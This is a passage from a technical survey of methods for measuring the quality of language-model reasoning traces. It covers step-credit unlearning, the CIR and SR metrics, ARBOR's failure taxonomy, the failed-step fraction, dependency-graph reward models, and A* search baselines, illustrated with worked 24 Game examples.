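3. Measure how much its confidence in aₙ changes, without letting it write any further reasoning.

The interventional step credit is

cₙ = | ℓ_original(aₙ) − ℓ_adjusted(aₙ) |,

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For the Boolean expression, one would make the model less likely to write "true and false is false" and see whether it became less confident in the answer.

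The measure tests whether the computation that would produce the step also supports the model's answer. It doesn't test the written step itself, because the step's text never appears in the input. The model also can't compensate by writing the step out again. The measure uses an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether unlearning the step made the model more or less confident.

In a test on 50 correct traces, deleting the steps with the lowest credit generally preserved accuracy better than deleting steps chosen by either of two earlier measures, one of them the attention score from ATTNPO. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar whether the unlearned steps had high or low credit, which is some evidence that unlearning doesn't just damage the model overall.

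Li and colleagues then used the scores in training. They labelled the top-scoring 40% of steps as important, trained another model to predict these labels, and combined the predictions with a reward for short, correct answers. The training gave less credit to unimportant steps in correct solutions and did not penalise important steps for length. Responses became up to 62% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by as much as 8.4 percentage points over the original models, which had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The reward for brevity accounts for some of the reduction in length.

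### Influence under outcome rewards

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that a model uses its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this with two metrics. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), compares the model's confidence in its answer after each part of the trace with its confidence after the whole trace:

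CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CIR is near zero if the model is as confident in the answer at the start as at the end. With logarithms to base 2, CIR is about 0.4 if pₖ jumps from 0 to 1 after 40% of the tokens. A long series of checks after the jump therefore lowers the score, even if the model needed everything before the jump.

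The second metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace makes sense on its own. A program deletes any explicit statement of the answer from the trace. A second model then answers twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A match doesn't guarantee that the answer is right or that the trace contains every necessary step.

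Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 reasoning tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended below 0.15, models trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the written steps were probably unnecessary there. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee that written steps influence the answer, although Basu and Chakraborty's explanation might suggest that it does.

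On eight tasks where both metrics had been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on 64 reasoning traces from a stronger model, without the final answers. After reinforcement learning, CIR reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the traces, and SR reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved.

Adding CIR or SR to the reward improved the scores without any traces from a stronger model, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn a high SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removes restatements of the question, and the scores still improved.

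## Dead ends, repetition and abandoned branches

Whether a sentence is useful in a search depends on what has already been tried. Steps 2 and 5 of the 24 Game trace contain the same sum, 4 + 4 = 8. Step 2 derives a new result, while step 5 repeats one that step 3 has already ruled out. Step 4, "Back to 4, 4, 10", is justified because 8, 10 is a dead end. If the trace had gone back from 4, 6 without trying 4 × 6, the same words would have been premature.

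Looking for repeated text can also flag steps that aren't repeats. At the start of the game, 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 6, 9 and 13, but after step 1 it leaves 4 and 6. A model that writes this sum in both places has explored two different states. To classify a step, a judge therefore needs to know what the trace had established when the model wrote it.

### How ARBOR tracks the state

ARBOR, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps a record of this kind in three stages. First, a language model called the parser assigns each step one of seven operations and puts its content into a fixed notation, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact. The parser's input includes the neighbouring steps but no summary of the solution, so it labels what a step does without judging whether it was a good idea.

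| Operation | Effect on the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | Adds a result below the one it depends on | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Assume | Opens a branch for a hypothesis | "Suppose the last move is 4 × 6" |
| Verify | Notes a verdict on a result | "4 × 6 is 24, yes" |
| Prune | Closes a branch | "No combination of 8 and 10 gives 24" |
| Confirm | Commits to an answer | "The answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4)" |
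| Restate | Notes that the trace mentions a result again | "Back to 4, 4, 10" |
| Meta | None | "Let me think" |

The second stage is the engine, an ordinary program that applies these operations in order and builds a tree. Each node holds a result and the state at that point, such as the numbers still unused. The engine identifies the node each step refers to. At step 5, 4 + 4 = 8 already has a node, which step 3 closed, so the engine records a return to that node.

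The engine also uses three tests, called oracles:

- Sound: does the result follow from the state and the rules?
- Viable: can the solver still reach a correct, complete solution from this state?
- Accept: is the answer correct and complete?

The first oracle tests validity, and the second tests effectiveness, meaning viability. No oracle tests necessity. The engine detects repetition by looking for an earlier node with the same content.

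In the third stage, fixed rules compare each step with the tree and the oracles' verdicts. The rules define eleven types of failure, in three groups. These types are more precise than Lu and colleagues' classes because each is defined by a test that a program can run.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Re-derivation | Working out 13 − 9 = 4 again after trying other sums |
| Repetition | Derive-after-prune | Trying 4 + 4 = 8 at step 5, after step 3 has ruled it out |
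| Repetition | Redundant re-verification | Checking 4 × 6 = 24 a second time |
| Repetition | Subgoal churn | Returning to the aim of making a 6 without having made progress on it |
| Underthinking | Branch abandonment | Leaving 4, 4, 10 without trying 10 − 4 |
| Underthinking | Subgoal abandonment | Setting out to make a 6 and never making it, although it is possible |
| Underthinking | Post-answer attempt | Trying other sums after finding a full solution |
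| Unsupported deduction | Premature finalisation | Answering 4 × (10 − 4), which uses 4 twice and leaves out 9 and 13 |
| Unsupported deduction | Infeasible derivation | Adding the 9 at step 2, after step 1 has used it |
| Unsupported deduction | False rejection | Ruling out 4, 4, 10 because of a wrong calculation |
| Unsupported deduction | False verdict | Confirming that a block is clear when another is on top of it |

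The last example comes from Blocksworld because ARBOR doesn't define false verdicts for the 24 Game. When a model makes another attempt after reaching an answer, other researchers usually call it overthinking, but Li and colleagues classify it as underthinking because the model abandons a finished solution.

ARBOR's test of a retreat does not take into account what the model has already tried. If the trace had abandoned 8, 10 right after step 2, without trying any combination, ARBOR would still count the retreat as justified, even though it would have been right only by luck.

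### How experts rated the labels

Li and colleagues applied ARBOR to 11,718 traces of Qwen3-8B working on problems from the 24 Game, PlanBench and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles whose clues determine who lives in which house. Four language model researchers read steps that ARBOR or simpler methods had flagged, in context, and judged whether each one was the failure it was flagged as. The table gives the share of flagged steps that they confirmed.

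| Failure | ARBOR | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 64% | 62% (similar meaning), 49% (repeated phrases) |
| Abandoned branch or subgoal | 32% | 27% (switch words) |
| Post-answer attempt | 77% | 11% (redundant text after the answer) |
| Unsupported deduction | 78% | 9% (process reward model), 11% (low token confidence) |

The 9% partly reflects how the comparison was set up. The process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained on mathematics, and Li and colleagues had it flag the lowest-scoring 1–2% of steps in each trace, even if the trace contained no errors. The result suggests that this model transfers poorly to puzzles and plans, but the 9% isn't a general error rate for process reward models.

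The experts also rejected about two-thirds of the abandonments that ARBOR flagged. For 11 steps in this category, they couldn't tell from the text whether the branch was still workable. They settled nine of these cases after seeing the engine's record, but ARBOR's precision stayed at 32%. Its results on abandoned branches are therefore less reliable than its results on unsupported deductions.

### Justified and premature switches

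In one trace, the model switched approaches prematurely. Given 1, 7, 8 and 12, it started with a plan to multiply 12 by 2 and looked for a way to make the 2. It tried 7 − 1 = 6, then abandoned the plan and moved on to 12 − 8 = 4. The plan would have worked, since 8 − 7 + 1 = 2.

Earlier researchers looked for switches between branches by counting words like "alternatively". Li and colleagues found that half of the switches flagged this way left a branch that could not lead to a solution. Penalising these words in training would therefore discourage models from leaving dead ends as well as from abandoning branches too early. Only 3.3% of the flagged steps met ARBOR's definition of abandonment, so that definition evidently requires more than leaving a state that could still lead to a solution.

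The model is less likely to return to a branch it rejected for a false reason than to one it merely left. On the 24 Game, it returned to 71% of abandoned branches but only 18% of wrongly rejected ones. Larger models don't seem to switch prematurely any less often. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters abandoned branches at about the same rate, whereas derive-after-prune became rarer with each increase in size.

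### What each failure costs

Li and colleagues used an odds ratio to measure how strongly each failure is linked to wrong answers. The ratio compares the odds of a wrong answer in traces with the failure to the odds in traces without it, for the same task and length. If 20% of traces without the failure end in a wrong answer, an odds ratio of 10 means that about 71% of traces with it do, and a ratio of 0.37 means that about 8% do.

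The last column of the table gives the median share of the trace that one failure affects. For an abandoned or wrongly rejected branch, the affected text is what the model writes before it returns to the branch, or the rest of the trace if it never does. For most unsupported deductions, the affected text is the later work on that result and its consequences.

| Type | Odds ratio | Odds ratio within the same problem | Share of trace affected |
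|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | 0.98 | 1.49 | 0.3% |
| Derive-after-prune | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.4% |
| Redundant re-verification | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.3% |
| Subgoal churn | 1.28 | 1.24 | 0.3% |
| Branch abandonment | 1.07 | 0.83 | 20.8% |
| Subgoal abandonment | 1.24 | 1.18 | 46.7% |
| Post-answer attempt | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.7% |
| Premature finalisation | 10.12 | 10.25 | 4.9% |
| Infeasible derivation | 2.90 | 4.57 | 2.6% |
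| False rejection | 0.87 | 1.03 | 37.5% |
| False verdict | 1.70 | 1.19 | 0.4% |

The ratio of 10 for premature finalisation is largely due to how the failure is defined. It occurs when the model commits to an answer that fails the acceptance test, so a trace that ends there is automatically wrong. If we count only answers that the model later revised, the ratio falls to 2.11. Within the same problem it is 1.41, which is compatible with no effect.

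Infeasible derivations are stronger evidence that invalid steps lead to wrong answers. On the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on at least one infeasible derivation, compared with 1% of right answers. The model never checked 44% of these steps, and its first check wrongly passed another 32%.

Abandoned and wrongly rejected branches mostly just use extra tokens. The model often used a fifth or more of the trace elsewhere, but it usually found another route to the answer, so the odds ratios are close to 1.

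### Why repeated checks go with right answers

Redundant re-verification may just be a sign that the search has gone well, since a model usually needs something that looks like a solution before it can check it repeatedly. On the 24 Game, 67% of these repeated checks concerned a result on the path to the final answer. The ratio of 0.37 for redundant re-verification therefore doesn't show that repeating a check makes an answer more likely to be right. Post-answer attempts have an even lower ratio because they occur only in traces that already contain a correct solution.

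Easier problems explain part of the association, since the ratio rises to 0.48 within the same problem. The checks reversed an earlier verdict in only 0.5% of cases on ZebraLogic, 0.8% on the 24 Game and 4.9% on PlanBench. Li and colleagues didn't test whether removing them lowered accuracy, so the checks' effect on the answer is unknown.

Although the result is only an association, it is a reason not to treat every unnecessary step as a fault. On these tasks, a metric that penalized redundant checks would give lower scores to traces that are more likely to be right. It makes more sense to count such steps as extra token use, which was small here. Redundant checks took up 1.2% of all tokens, and the four kinds of repetition together took up at most 3.4%.

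Repetition also explains few of the cases where the model ran out of tokens. Li and colleagues looked at 441 unfinished traces for which another attempt at the same question had finished. They estimate that removing the repetition would have let only 2% of them finish. Dead ends used more tokens. On the 24 Game, the median unfinished trace used 3,180 tokens on steps in dead states, about twice as many as a finished trace for the same question. Across the three tasks, only about a sixth of the tokens used in dead regions came from returning to them.

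All these results come from one family of models and from tasks where a program can check whether a state is viable. Li and colleagues have not tested whether acting on ARBOR's labels improves a model.

### The failed-step fraction

Most problems have no such program. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, use a simpler measure that needs only a language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turns a trace into a graph of steps and marks the failed ones, and the failed-step fraction is

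number of failed steps / number of all steps.

A step counts as failed if it belongs to a branch the model abandoned, whether or not the step is correct. Of the five calculations in the 24 Game trace, the two attempts at 4 + 4 = 8 are failed steps, so the fraction is 2/5. A trace that goes straight to a wrong answer scores zero because it abandons no branch. The measure does not distinguish abandoning a dead branch from abandoning a viable one, whereas ARBOR does.

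Feng and colleagues collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions were 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 difficult science questions. Hard questions tend to produce both more failed branches and more wrong answers, so the researchers compared each trace only with others for the same question. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right for all ten models, in both subjects. Shorter traces and traces with less reviewing were also right more often, but this pattern was less consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did better on mathematics when it reviewed more.

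The fraction can also help choose among answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, choosing whichever of 64 traces had the lowest fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice. Feng and colleagues call this causal evidence, but choosing among traces doesn't change them. The result shows that a lower fraction predicts correct answers, which could be true even if failed branches did no harm.

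### Removing failed branches

To test for harm directly, Feng and colleagues edited 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers. They cut each trace at the end of its first or last failed branch and had the model continue it eight times. They then repeated this with the branch removed, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

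| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias what the model does next, even after it has backtracked.

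The choice of traces weakens this conclusion. Suppose a model succeeds half the time from some point, and its next branch changes that chance to 80% or 20% with equal probability. On average, the branch does no harm. But four-fifths of the traces that end wrong go through the bad branch, so the average chance of success after the branch is only 32% among those traces. Removing the branch would seem to raise accuracy from 32% to 50%.

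For this reason, cutting almost any stretch from the end of a failing trace should help. A fairer test would include traces that ended correctly, or compare removing failed branches with removing other passages of the same length. The results for summaries are also hard to interpret. For DeepSeek-R1, summarizing failed branches worked almost as well as removing them, which suggests that information about a failed attempt does little harm, but summarizing the first branch in gpt-oss-120b's traces barely helped.

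### Dependency graphs

A tree gives each step only one predecessor, but many steps combine several results. In the 24 Game, for example, 4 × 6 = 24 uses the 4 from step 1 and the 6 from step 6. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (February 2026), Zhang and colleagues therefore represent a trace as a directed acyclic graph, in which a step can have several parents and links never form a loop. A language model goes through the steps in order and picks each one's parents from a shortlist containing the current line of reasoning and the ends of some other branches. A program then merges each unbranched run of steps into a single node.

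The graph supports two ways of comparing traces. The first compares summaries of the whole structure to look for needless branches, restarts and jumps. The second compares the text of the main path from the question to the answer to look for errors and wordiness in individual steps. In the 24 Game trace, the main path is the three moves of the solution, so the repeated sum at step 5 is a fault in the structure. An error such as "13 − 9 = 5" in step 1 would be a fault on the main path.

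Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare pairs of traces in this way and trained a smaller model, the Thinking Reward Model, on 103,000 of the resulting preferences. Both traces in every pair reached the right answer, so the smaller model had to learn differences in reasoning quality. On new pairs, it picked the preferred trace 88.6% of the time, compared with 46.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This mainly shows that the Thinking Reward Model learned DeepSeek's preferences, since the same procedure produced the test labels.

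How well the scorer picks answers is more informative. When it chose from 16 traces by Qwen3-8B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 44.7% to 64.0%, even though it had never trained on a wrong answer. So traces with better structure are more often right, which agrees with the results on failed steps.

Zhang and colleagues also used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning:

r = r_v · (1 − α + α · σ(r_t)).

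Here r_v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_t is the model's score for the trace, and σ maps that score to the range from 0 to 1. With α = 0.2, a right answer receives a reward between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong answer receives 0 whatever its trace score, so the reward can discourage wasteful traces without favoring a wrong answer over a right one. It raised average accuracy by up to 3.9 points compared with rewarding correctness alone.

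### Search cost relative to A*

None of these measures shows whether the model could have avoided a dead end. To find out, one can run a search algorithm on the same problem and compare how many states it and the model examine. The usual baseline is A*, which ranks states by f, the cost so far plus an estimate h of the remaining cost.

The baseline depends on h, known as the heuristic. To guarantee a cheapest solution, h only has to avoid overestimating, but the claim that A* is efficient rests on a stricter condition, consistency. For every move from s to s′ with cost c,

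h(s) ≤ c + h(s′).

With a consistent heuristic, A* examines no more states than any other algorithm that has the same information and guarantees an optimal solution, apart from differences in tie-breaking. A better heuristic can still reduce the number.

In the 24 Game, a state with k numbers needs k − 1 more moves to reach one number. The heuristic h = k − 1 is consistent, but it makes f equal to 3 for every state, so f doesn't distinguish 8, 10 from 4, 6. If h is the true distance to 24, which is infinite for a dead state, A* can go straight to the goal and examine only four states. The repeat visit to 8, 10 is wasteful by either standard, because A* doesn't examine the same state twice. The first visit is wasteful compared with the search that uses the true distance, but with h = k − 1 it may just be an arbitrary choice between tied states.

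#### Searchformer

In an early comparison of this kind, _Beyond A*_ (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) trained small models from scratch on A* traces for mazes and Sokoban. It then had a Sokoban model write 32 traces for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan if it was shorter than the original trace, and trained the model further on the resulting data. After three rounds, the model, Searchformer, found an optimal plan for 93.7% of new puzzles in at least one of 64 attempts. Its successful traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

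This doesn't contradict the theory, because the A* program used a rough heuristic. It matched each box with the nearest dock and added up the distances, ignoring walls and the other boxes. Searchformer could learn a better guide from its training puzzles, and it didn't have to guarantee that its plan was optimal.

The comparison also makes the model look somewhat better than it should. Lehnert and colleagues measured length in tokens, and only for puzzles the model solved. They checked the plan but not whether the trace was a valid search, and Valmeekam and colleagues later showed that a plan can be correct even when its trace is invalid. Some of the saving could therefore come from leaving out necessary entries.

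#### A* post-training

_Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training_ (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) avoids this last problem by giving credit only for valid proofs. The paper's problems consist of facts and rules in plain English. In one example, the goal is to prove that Gary is quiet, given that Gary is nice. The sample proof derives that Gary is furry, smart, cold and quiet, in that order. The other steps don't depend on Gary being smart, so the shortest proof has three steps and the four-step sample has an efficiency of 3/4.

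The researchers also count how many different facts a proof uses as premises, which is closer to the number of items A* examines. The sample is fully efficient by that measure, because no later step uses the fact that Gary is smart.

They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on traces from three searches: A* with the true remaining cost, A* with an estimate of that cost from a simplified problem, and Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with the estimate set to zero. They then trained some of the models further with reinforcement learning. One reward was 1 for a correct proof that matched the cost of the A* search, 0.5 for a correct proof with twice that cost, and 0 for an incorrect proof.

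On ProofWriter, whose problems are fairly small, the larger Llama model reached up to 93.5% accuracy and 97.5% efficiency after training. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given only worked examples in its prompt, reached 79.6% accuracy and 94.3% efficiency. The Llama models solved almost nothing before training.

On a second dataset with larger search spaces, models that first learned from A* with the best heuristic, the true remaining cost, wrote efficient proofs but solved few problems. Those that learned from Dijkstra's algorithm solved the most problems but searched the least efficiently. Opedal and colleagues suggest that the true cost is hard to learn when the search space is large. A trace from a perfectly informed search shows which steps to take but little of the exploration that a less informed solver needs.

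Rewards involved a similar trade-off on ProofWriter, where rewarding only correctness gave the highest accuracy, while rewards that included the amount of search gave shorter searches. Efficiency is measured only on the problems a model solves, so a model that solves only the easy ones can look efficient. The amount of search is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of problems solved and the heuristic behind the baseline.
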